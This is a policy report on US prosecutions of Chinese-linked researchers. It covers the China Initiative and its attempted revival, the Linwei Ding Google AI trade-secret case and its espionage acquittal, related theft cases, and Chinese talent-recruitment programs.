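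The consequences could be severe even for researchers whom the NIH cleared. Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, died by suicide in July 2024, after an NIH inquiry had ended without a finding against her. Northwestern had closed her laboratory that spring, and her family is suing the university, which denies their allegations. proto.life's *The Real Danger of a Biological Cold War with China* (2021) described other researchers whose lives were "ruined" even though the authorities eventually cleared them.

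### The February 2022 speech

Matthew Olsen ordered a review of the initiative soon after he took over the Justice Department's National Security Division in late 2021. He announced the result on February 23, 2022, a month after the department dropped the case against Chen. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said the initiative was "not the right approach."

He gave three main reasons. Grouping cases under China's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for people with Chinese ties. Scientists had told him that the grant fraud cases were creating a chilling atmosphere that damaged American research. Russia, Iran and North Korea were also dangerous, so he wanted a strategy that covered them too. He added that people who fear the department are less likely to help it, including those whom the Chinese government tries to intimidate.

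Olsen told reporters he did not believe investigators had singled out professors because of their ethnicity, according to Oneindia's *After criticism, US drops name of Trump's 'China Initiative'*. In the speech, he said genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. On his account, the department had made a mistake in how it presented its cases, and perhaps in which ones it chose.

The new rules substantially changed how the department handled cases against professors. Olsen's division in Washington would supervise these cases and weigh the evidence of intent, the materiality of the omission and the link to national or economic security. Prosecutors would consider civil or administrative penalties instead of criminal charges. Researchers who voluntarily corrected old disclosures could normally expect to avoid prosecution. Under these rules, the department would probably not have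 charged Chen or Hu.

The Justice Department continued to prosecute espionage, hacking and theft, and Olsen said that the Chinese government "stands apart" as a threat. The department also continued at least one academic case, against Tao, whose trial began a few weeks after the speech. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up a Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile states from acquiring sensitive technology. Two of the first five cases it announced involved trade secrets and China, AIP reported. One was about an engineer accused of stealing source code who had tried to join the Thousand Talents Plan.

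The department also pursued universities in civil court. The Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics describes False Claims Act cases over foreign support that universities had left out of grant applications. The act lets the government recover money from those who deceive it. Stanford paid $1.9 million in 2023 to settle one of these claims. The cases gave universities a reason to check their professors' forms, but they did not put any professor at risk of prison.

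### Was it worth having?

The program's defenders have good evidence that the threat is real. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, theft by insiders and collaboration used as cover. The most impressive conviction of the period was of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. Bloom (2022), in *The China Initiative Wasn’t Racist*, calls the program "fairly successful" and blames its end on political lobbying.

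Republican members of Congress objected to Olsen's remedy. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Babin (2022), they argued that the department should keep the program and fix mishandled cases individually. They cited the FBI director's statement that agents opened a new investigation connected to China about every 12 hours.

That is about 730 investigations a year, while the initiative produced 77 cases in three years. The suspicions may still have been justified, because counterintelligence agents often want to watch a spy or disrupt an operation rather than go to court, and some suspects are out of reach in China. But the number of investigations isn't a measure of how much theft there is, because people under investigation may be innocent.

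Gooden told the House that so many defendants were Chinese because foreign governments tend to recruit people of their own origin, and that the department's review had found no biased cases (McKenzie, 2024, *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative*). The recruitment explanation is plausible for espionage, but it explains less about cases over grant forms, which scientists of every background fill in carelessly.

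Chu and Hirono (2025), two Democratic critics of the program who organized a letter from members of Congress, reply that closing it "did not hamper" work against Chinese espionage. The record mostly supports them. Belgium arrested Xu seven months before the initiative began, and prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding two years after it ended. Prosecutors evidently did not need the program to bring strong theft cases. Its distinctive contribution was the cases against academics, which had the worst record in court.

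Defenders of the initiative can still argue that a named program attracts money, trained agents and attention from senior officials, and that without these, some thefts went undetected after 2022. Nobody outside the government can test that. The critics' claim that the program scared scientists into leaving is based on surveys and career data.

The China Initiative securitized talent by organizing prosecutions around China and treating an omission on a form as part of a Chinese assault on the United States, not by trying Tan for theft.

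### Attempts to bring it back

House Republicans have tried to revive the program in two ways, one of which is an instruction attached to the Justice Department's annual budget. The House included the instruction in its materials for fiscal year 2024, and Chu and Hirono note that Congress rejected it in two successive years. It returned in the report for fiscal year 2026, which called the closure "deeply irresponsible" and directed the department to reopen an office to counter Chinese espionage in companies and universities.

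The House Appropriations Committee approved that package 34 to 28 in September 2025, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. More than 1,000 academics signed a letter against the instruction, and negotiators removed it before the final vote in January 2026. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) quotes Gang Chen, who is still at MIT, as saying the initiative had "misdirected and ruined lives."

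The other route is a separate law. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for Gooden's bill to create a "CCP Initiative," named after the Chinese Communist Party. Twenty-three Democrats voted for it, most of them from competitive districts. The Biden White House opposed the bill, and the Senate never passed it.

Rep. Lance Gooden reintroduced the bill in February 2025. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 14 to 9 in March 2026, according to his office's *Gooden Bill Targeting CCP Espionage, IP Theft Advances to House Floor*. In June the committee formally sent it to the full House, which had not yet voted on it.

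The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) would give the new program its own resources, separate it from work on other hostile states and end it after six years. It again names researchers in laboratories and universities as possible "nontraditional collectors." The attorney general would have to report to Congress each year on ten subjects, including China's use of AI for theft. The list omits acquittals, dropped charges and defendants' ethnicity, so Congress could not use the reports to check for the failures that ended the first program.

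The bill might change less than its supporters or opponents expect. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1468, Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost less than $500,000 through 2031. That would barely pay for one experienced prosecutor for two years, so the Justice Department would presumably move existing staff into the new program.

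Some defense lawyers think the old approach has already returned without a law. *US scientists and executives under renewed scrutiny over China ties* (Seitz, 2025) reported that the law firm Nixon Peabody had seen a sharp rise in calls from professors and universities contacted by investigators. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a partner there who had defended Gang Chen, spoke of "China Initiative 2.0." He had many clients whose homes had been searched or who had been stopped at the border, though most had not been charged (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*).

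Fisher is in a good position to notice a change, but he sees only people who need a lawyer, and his firm earns money from such cases. Events at the University of Michigan offer some support for his view. The World Socialist Web Site's *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide of University of Michigan* (2026) counts five Chinese researchers there whom the administration has prosecuted, though the site is far-left and hostile to the prosecutions. The first of these cases was about smuggling a crop fungus, not espionage or grant forms. Another Michigan scientist, the semiconductor researcher Danhao Wang, died by suicide in March 2026, shortly after federal agents questioned him.

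Outsiders can count prosecutions from court records, as MIT Technology Review did for the first initiative. Investigations that end without charges usually leave no public record, so for now there is no comparable way to measure the second initiative.

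## What have prosecutions over stolen AI trade secrets established?

American prosecutors have proved in court that engineers steal AI secrets, but they have had more trouble proving whom the defendants meant to help. In January 2026, a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage. It was the first conviction for stealing AI secrets to benefit a foreign government, but the trial judge acquitted him of that charge in August. His convictions for ordinary theft still stand. Most of the failed cases against professors depended on grant forms, while theft cases usually depend on copied files, so prosecutors can often show exactly what a defendant took.

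### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

Congress created both offenses in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Prosecutors can charge both offenses over the same files, as the Department of Justice did in its *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding.

| | Trade secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
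|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Beneficiary | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner | Not required |
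| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

In some respects economic espionage is the easier charge to prove. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard Ding's case in San Francisco, held in 2025 that prosecutors need not prove that the foreign government sponsored the theft or that the thief handed anything over. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he thought a reputational, strategic or tactical benefit could be enough. The beneficiary can also be a "foreign instrumentality," which includes any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A Chinese public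 university would probably qualify, but most private startups would not.

But prosecutors must prove that when the defendant stole, he intended the theft to benefit that government or knew that it would. An engineer who copies chip designs to sell to a private company in Shenzhen commits theft. If he knows that the company will use them to build a computer for a Chinese ministry, he also commits economic espionage. If he first thinks of the ministry six months after copying the files, the copying was only theft, because criminal law generally requires the act and the intent to coincide.

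### What Ding copied

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centers. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the centers' hardware and software.

He began uploading documents to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued for almost a year. He copied the contents of files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google logged employees' file transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

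Reports differ on how much he took. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives more than two thousand pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that jurors considered just over 100 documents. The smaller figures probably cover only the material that prosecutors called trade secrets.

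The indictment sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned Google's own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and the machines and software built around it. Two concerned Google's systems for linking thousands of GPUs, and two concerned a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). No category covered Google's model weights or training methods. The documents would have helped someone build a large AI computer, but that person would still have needed the chips and a team that knew how to train a model.

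### Two companies in China

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to make software to speed up AI work on GPUs. According to the emails, the chief executive had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent five months in China from late October and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

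By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup incubator led by Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive. In November, an affiliate of MiraclePlus agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7% stake, and Ding pitched the company at an investor conference in Beijing. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group that month mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

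Ding did not tell Google about either company. He also looked to the Chinese state for support. A Zhisuan presentation in November cited the State Council's 2017 AI plan. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent program, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities as possible customers.

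### How Google found out

Google noticed Ding only after he uploaded more files from China on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything but did not mention the earlier uploads. On December 14 he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and on December 26 he resigned.

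Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security cameras had recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when he was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this to make it look as though he was at work.

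The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his flight, more than 19 months after the first upload, and arrested him on March 6, 2024. Google already restricted the most sensitive files to people who needed them, so tighter access rules might not have stopped him. Closer monitoring of what he copied would have been more likely to work.

### The verdict and the acquittal

The original indictment contained four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with an indictment for seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets.

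At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers presented him as a typical Silicon Valley founder preparing to leave his employer. According to The Wire China, they said he had copied the notes to help him remember his own work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on January 29 after deliberating for three hours, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

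Chhabria had doubted the espionage theory since before the trial. When he allowed the charges to proceed in 2025, he found that Zhisuan's plans to serve public bodies were enough for an indictment. But he thought it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese government rather than use an opportunity it offered to benefit himself.

The timing of the evidence made this problem worse. The copying in the indictment ended on April 17, 2023, but every event the indictment listed as evidence of intent to benefit China's government took place that November or December. At a hearing in June 2026, prosecutors also relied on evidence from September and October 2023. Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

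Prosecutors replied that a jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that downloading the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime, so his intentions at that time counted. Chhabria answered that the theft was already complete by April and that prosecutors had not told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences."

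On June 15 the judge rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Two weeks later he upheld the theft convictions but postponed a decision on espionage, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. In passages of the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with China's government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence, he wrote, suggested only that by the last months of 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government." Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage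 after US jury conviction* (2026) quotes Chhabria calling the case a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

The judge overturned the espionage conviction, but many web pages still describe it as if it stood. The Justice Department's press release and a think tank's policy brief, FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), date from just after the verdict. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still reported the conviction in October, two months after the judge's ruling.

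### The sentence and the appeals

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. As MLex (2026) reported, they argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product. Federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for thefts that cause, or are intended to cause, larger losses, so the value of files that a thief never used can greatly affect the sentence.

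On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today (2026) reports a $25,000 fine. Chhabria may have deliberately kept the prison term under a year, because immigration law can treat a theft sentence of a full year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation much harder to avoid.

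Other engineers have received shorter and longer sentences for trade secret theft. Xiaolang Zhang got 120 days for taking files about Apple's self-driving car project, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024). Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing technology that the US government uses to detect missile launches, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Prosecutors can therefore win a long sentence without an espionage conviction when the stolen technology is plainly dangerous.

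The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The standard for the government's appeal may be less demanding than The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says, because the appeals court will consider the question afresh and must read the evidence in the way most favorable to the jury's verdict.

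The government's better argument concerns the phrase about making money. Customers normally benefit from what they buy, so someone who plans to sell a powerful AI computer to a state agency may well know that the agency will benefit. That argument would not close the gap between the copying in April and the evidence from the autumn. In their commentary *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) stress that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

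### Sanctions without an espionage conviction

On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus, and MiraclePlus's management company under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names all five. The act, which became law on January 5, 2023, requires sanctions on foreign people and organizations that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy.

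The act requires neither a criminal conviction nor a link to a foreign government, so the sanctions do not legally conflict with the acquittal. The standard of proof is also much lower than in a criminal trial. Earlier in 2026, the United States used the act against a Russian broker of hacking tools that had bought secrets from an executive at a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris.

Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The Treasury imposed partial sanctions on them, which restrict particular dealings without freezing all of a company's assets. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that Americans have until January 19, 2027, to wind down certain transactions.

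The case for sanctioning Zhisuan is fairly clear, because Ding ran it and raised money by promising to reproduce Google's technology. The public case against MiraclePlus is weaker. It invested in Zhisuan, but the indictment does not accuse it of knowing that Ding had stolen anything. Sanctions on MiraclePlus could also make it harder for unrelated startups in its program to find American investors.

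China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### Theft for China or for himself?

After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen Google's secrets "on behalf of China's government," and FDD described the case in similar terms. The phrase suggests that someone in the government had asked for the files or expected to receive them, but no evidence of that emerged at trial.

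Prosecutors made the more modest argument that Ding meant to help two Chinese government-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips. The Shanghai application and the Zhisuan memo suggest that he wanted state customers and money. But startup founders in many countries seek government contracts and quote official plans to please investors, so neither document proves that he stole the files for that purpose.

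Ding's intentions should matter in deciding whether his theft was economic espionage. Some people who see the theft as a national security matter would disagree, because the Chinese government wants domestic AI computing and can put pressure on private companies, so it would have gained from a successful Zhisuan whatever Ding wanted. This is a reasonable argument for controlling access to sensitive technology. Applied to the espionage statute, it would make almost any theft for a Chinese AI company economic espionage and leave little purpose for the separate offense of trade secret theft.

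The opposite view is that prosecutors recast a private business venture as spying. They did add the espionage counts 11 months after the first indictment. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360.

That may be true of the espionage counts, but it is less convincing for the theft counts. In 2019 prosecutors charged Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had taken self-driving car files from Google before joining Uber. Both the victim and the alleged beneficiary were American. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months, longer than Ding's sentence. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

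Ding also got a colleague to scan his badge and signed a false statement about what he had kept. An ordinary founder who only wanted to remember his own work would not usually do either. The jury and the judge both rejected the innocent explanation. On the present record, Ding looks like a commercial thief who hoped that the Chinese state would become a customer. A successful appeal would mean that this hope can count as economic espionage, but it would not show that China had directed him.

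### Other cases since 2024

| Employer | Defendant | Charge or claim | Alleged beneficiary | Outcome or latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Linwei Ding | Theft and economic espionage | His startup and the Chinese government | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage; both sides appealing |
| Apple | Xiaolang Zhang | Theft of self-driving car secrets | XPeng, a private Chinese carmaker he planned to join | Guilty plea; 120 days in prison, February 2024 |
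| Google and other technology companies | Three engineers from Iran | Conspiracy, theft of processor secrets, obstruction | No government named, though files allegedly reached Iran | Charged February 2026 |
| A chip business | An Israeli citizen in Arizona | Conspiracy to steal chip design data | Unclear | Guilty plea; sentenced to time served |
| OpenAI | Abdulrahman Alfozan | Hiding a recording device | None named | In custody, October 2026 |
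| xAI | Xuechen Li | Civil claim over Grok secrets | OpenAI | Temporarily barred from AI work at OpenAI, September 2025 |
| xAI | OpenAI | Civil claim over hiring xAI staff | OpenAI | First complaint dismissed, February 2026 |
| Scale AI | A former employee and Mercor | Civil claim over customer documents | Mercor, an American rival | Filed September 2025 |

Some of these cases are only loosely about AI. The engineers from Iran allegedly took secrets about the security of phone processors, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* concerns semiconductor designs. Alfozan's case may not involve trade secrets. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reported that prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" as a reason to keep him in custody. That is different from alleging that the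 Saudi government would benefit.

The civil cases resemble Ding's, although the companies that stood to benefit were American. Li was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI said that he sold about $7 million of its stock, copied confidential files about its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI. A judge ordered him not to work on generative AI there while the case continued. xAI's allegations are close to what prosecutors proved against Ding, and an American lab could probably have used the files sooner than a new startup in Shanghai.

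xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired several xAI employees to get at the company's secrets. The same judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the first version of the complaint but allowed xAI to try again. She found that xAI had described suspicious conduct by former employees without alleging facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal or had used what they took. Like the prosecutors in Ding's case, xAI had much better evidence against individuals than against the organization that was supposed to benefit.

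### How often is a government behind the theft?

Only one of the five criminal cases in the table included economic espionage charges, and the judge overturned those convictions. In the other four, the named beneficiaries are private companies, which were American in three cases. Court cases are too selective a sample to show that governments are rarely behind the theft of AI secrets.

One reason is that the charge may not match the facts. Peter Williams, the L3Harris executive, sold hacking tools to a broker that openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. Prosecutors charged him with trade secret theft rather than espionage. He pleaded guilty and received more than seven years in prison. Prosecutors had little reason to add an element that is hard to prove when the simpler charge carried a long sentence. A count of espionage convictions would miss this case.

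Prosecutors have also proved state involvement in cases outside AI. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a California engineer, of economic espionage for selling DuPont's process for making a white pigment to state-owned Chinese companies. His contracts with them were worth more than $20 million, and they were far stronger evidence of state involvement than a slide about national policy. But prosecutors never convicted Pangang, the state-owned group that had bought the process, and they dropped their case against it in July 2026. State ownership was not enough to convict Fujian Jinhua in the Micron case either, as Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reported.

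The larger difficulty is that undetected thefts never become cases, and governments are probably better than startup founders at avoiding detection. Suppose insiders commit 100 thefts from AI companies, 20 for foreign governments and 80 for themselves or other companies. If the victims detect half of the commercial thefts but only a tenth of those for governments, they will know of 40 commercial thefts and two for governments, and the government share will look like about 5% instead of 20%.

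Prosecutors' choices can instead make state theft look more common than it is. If they prosecute both of the government cases and only four of the 40 commercial ones, leaving the rest to civil suits, governments will be behind a third of the prosecutions. All of these numbers are invented to illustrate how the same amount of state theft could look negligible or very common, depending on who detects it and which cases prosecutors pursue.

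Victims add to the uncertainty by not reporting thefts. A company that reports one may have to describe its secrets in court and admit to investors that it lost them, so it may prefer to dismiss the employee and demand the files back. Foreign agencies can also hack into a company without an insider, and prosecutors who bring hacking charges often use laws other than trade secret law.

Theft of tacit knowledge is even harder to detect or prove. If Ding had left Google with no documents and rebuilt parts of its system from memory, Google might never have noticed, and a prosecutor would have had to separate Google's trade secrets from the general skill he was free to take to a new job.

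## How does China recruit researchers from abroad?

American law allows a researcher to take a new job in China if they bring only general skills, and the Chinese government has paid for such moves since the 1980s. Its talent programs offer money, posts or status to scientists who move to China or agree to work there for part of the year. Few of these programs are specifically for AI. Chinese AI companies also recruit abroad with their own money, and they probably matter more to a typical AI researcher than government grants do.

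### The Thousand Talents Plan

In 2008, more than 90% of Chinese people who earned American doctorates stayed in the United States for at least five years. That year Li Yuanchao, who ran the Communist Party's personnel department, launched the Thousand Talents Plan to bring the best of them home. The plan was for academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Li wanted 2,000 people to return full-time and hoped they would make Chinese science more liberal.

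Most of the early recruits kept their jobs abroad. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, cites a sample of 501 early participants, of whom 73.5% had joined part-time. Part-timers usually spent two or three months a year in China, on much less generous terms:

| | Full-time | Part-time |
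|---|---|---|
| Research start-up money | 3.5 million yuan ($489,000) | 500,000 yuan ($70,000) |
| Settlement allowance | 1 to 1.5 million yuan | None |
| Extra pay | 400,000 yuan a year ($56,000) | 30,000 yuan per month in China ($4,000) |
| Housing | None | Apartment |

At these rates, someone who spent two months a year in China for five years would earn 300,000 yuan, or about $42,000. The $50,000 a month that a Wuhan university offered the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber was much higher than usual.

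The part-timers worried American officials more than the people who left for good. A part-timer can bring new results to China every year and may set up a laboratory there that mirrors her American one, whereas a scientist who moves back takes what she knows only once. Part-timers could also disappoint China, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had stopped accepting them in its own, older program around 2004 because too many took the award and rarely turned up.

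A youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, began in 2010 for scientists under 40 with at least three years of postdoctoral research. *The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China’s Military*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts nearly 3,600 offers between 2011 and 2018, two-thirds of them to people working in the United States. Another track recruited experts who were not Chinese. Under the official rules, translated in CSET's *Detailed Rules for the Thousand Talents Program High-Level Foreign Expert Project*, long-term recruits were entitled to 1 million yuan from the central government and another 3 to 5 million from their employer.

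The South China Morning Post's *As China and US spar over tech, scientists would rather not talk* quotes a Dutch government agency's estimate that almost 4,000 people of Chinese origin had left the United States through the plan. That looks too high. The plan had 7,000 to 8,000 participants by 2018. If that total includes about 3,500 from the youth branch, who moved full-time, and a quarter of the rest also moved full-time, about 4,600 people moved to China from all countries. If two-thirds of them came from the United States, that would be around 3,000. The Dutch figure may include part-timers, who had not left the United States.

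### Why Beijing stopped talking about it

Chinese universities and newspapers used to announce Thousand Talents awards, which gave American investigators a list of names. After the United States arrested several participants, Beijing toned down the publicity, as Meng reported in *China mutes volume on Thousand Talents Plan as US spy concerns rise*. A notice that leaked in autumn 2018 told recruiters to contact candidates by phone or fax and to leave the plan's name out of written invitations.

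The secrecy around China's recruitment programs protected innocent scientists from suspicion, but it also helped those who were hiding a second job. American officials could not tell the two groups apart, so the secrecy made them more suspicious of the programs as a whole.

### Qiming and the local programs

China reorganized the plan and kept recruiting. According to the National Academies, it merged five of the plan's branches in 2019 into a program for high-end foreign experts. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *2020 National Foreign Expert Project Application Guide* (2019) openly describes this program and several others. Its priorities include "stranglehold" fields, which depend on technologies that foreign countries could cut off.

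Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023) identified a different main successor called Qiming ("Enlightenment"), which the industry ministry runs. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources and more than 500 government documents. Qiming recruits in sensitive fields such as semiconductors, does not publish the names of the people it selects and does not appear on central government websites. Typical signing bonuses were 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One of the sources said most of those selected had studied at leading American universities. Reuters could not establish how many people Qiming had recruited.

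Provinces and cities also run their own recruitment programs, and had at least 183 by 2019. Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters, started its Kunpeng Plan that year to attract 200 technology experts in five years, and had recruited 48 by June 2022. The city of Wenzhou said it could invest up to 200 million yuan in each Kunpeng recruit, but its party personnel office had set aside only 85 million yuan for Kunpeng and similar programs in 2022. Either other departments were paying most of the cost or hardly any recruits received the maximum.

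Local governments also pay others to find candidates. Employers in the city of Huzhou could get up to 1.5 million yuan for recommending a candidate Qiming accepted, and one headhunter promised "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses" for successful referrals. These efforts sometimes brought in few people. Zhuji, a small city in the same province, reported more than 200 applicants in October 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back to China.

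China's current national scheme for young scientists requires successful applicants to resign from their overseas jobs. The *BIT opens 2025 program for overseas outstanding young talents* notice, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, invited applications from people born in 1985 or later who had a doctorate and normally 36 months of work abroad. The resignation requirement removes the problem of a hidden second employer, but it doesn't prevent applicants from copying material before they resign.

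### What a contract says

A researcher in the United States may join a foreign talent program as long as she discloses it, and only "malign" programs are off limits, as UCCS's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs and Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, a University of Colorado guide, explains. The National Science Foundation publishes real contracts to help researchers recognize the malign kind. In NSF's *Employment Contract*, which dates from 2016, a Chinese university hires an expert for five years. Its main terms have quite different legal consequences:

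| Term | Treatment under American rules today |
|---|---|
| Work in China at least 60 days a year, for a salary and temporary housing | Lawful if the American employer agrees. Deliberately hiding it from a federal funder can be a crime |
| Train two to six students, give talks and invite well-known scholars to lecture | Ordinary academic work, but the researcher may have to report it. A duty to recruit people into the talent program would be malign |
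| The Chinese university owns inventions made in its employment | Lawful for work done in China with Chinese money. Handing over an American employer's secret invention can be theft |
| Keep the contract secret from all third parties | Malign, because it requires the researcher to hide the job from her American employer and funder |
| Give six months' notice and get the university's consent before resigning | Possibly malign, if it means she can leave only in extraordinary circumstances |

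Congress did not define a malign program until 2022, after the parties signed this contract, so the contract was not legally malign at the time. The researcher still had to report the job on any grant application that asked about it.

The terms above do not include any instruction to bring American secrets to China. Suppose a researcher spends a summer there teaching a method for training language models that she has already published. If her university and funder know about the job, she has done nothing wrong. If she lied about it on a grant form, she may have committed a crime, even though the lectures were harmless. If she also took confidential code from a company that sponsors her American laboratory, that is probably theft, and disclosing the job would not excuse it. Under export law, she may also need a license to share controlled chip technology in China, even if nobody objects to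 her job.

Engineers at AI companies who hide a second job seldom have federal grants to lose, but they risk dismissal because their employment contracts usually forbid second jobs. Hiding the job is not normally a crime in itself. Linwei Ding applied to a talent program in Shanghai, but his crime was copying Google's files.

### The K visa

The K visa is meant to let young scientists come to China on their own initiative, without being selected by a talent program. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, adopted it on August 7, 2025, and it took effect on October 1. The legal change was small. China Briefing (2025) describes it as two new sub-items in the rules on foreigners' entry and exit.

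The K visa allows more entries, longer validity and longer stays than China's 12 other ordinary visas, according to the government notice *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025). Applicants do not need a Chinese employer to sponsor them. The notice left the qualifications to "relevant Chinese authorities." It is also unclear how freely holders can take ordinary jobs. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* lists work among the permitted activities, but other descriptions mention only research, business and exchanges.

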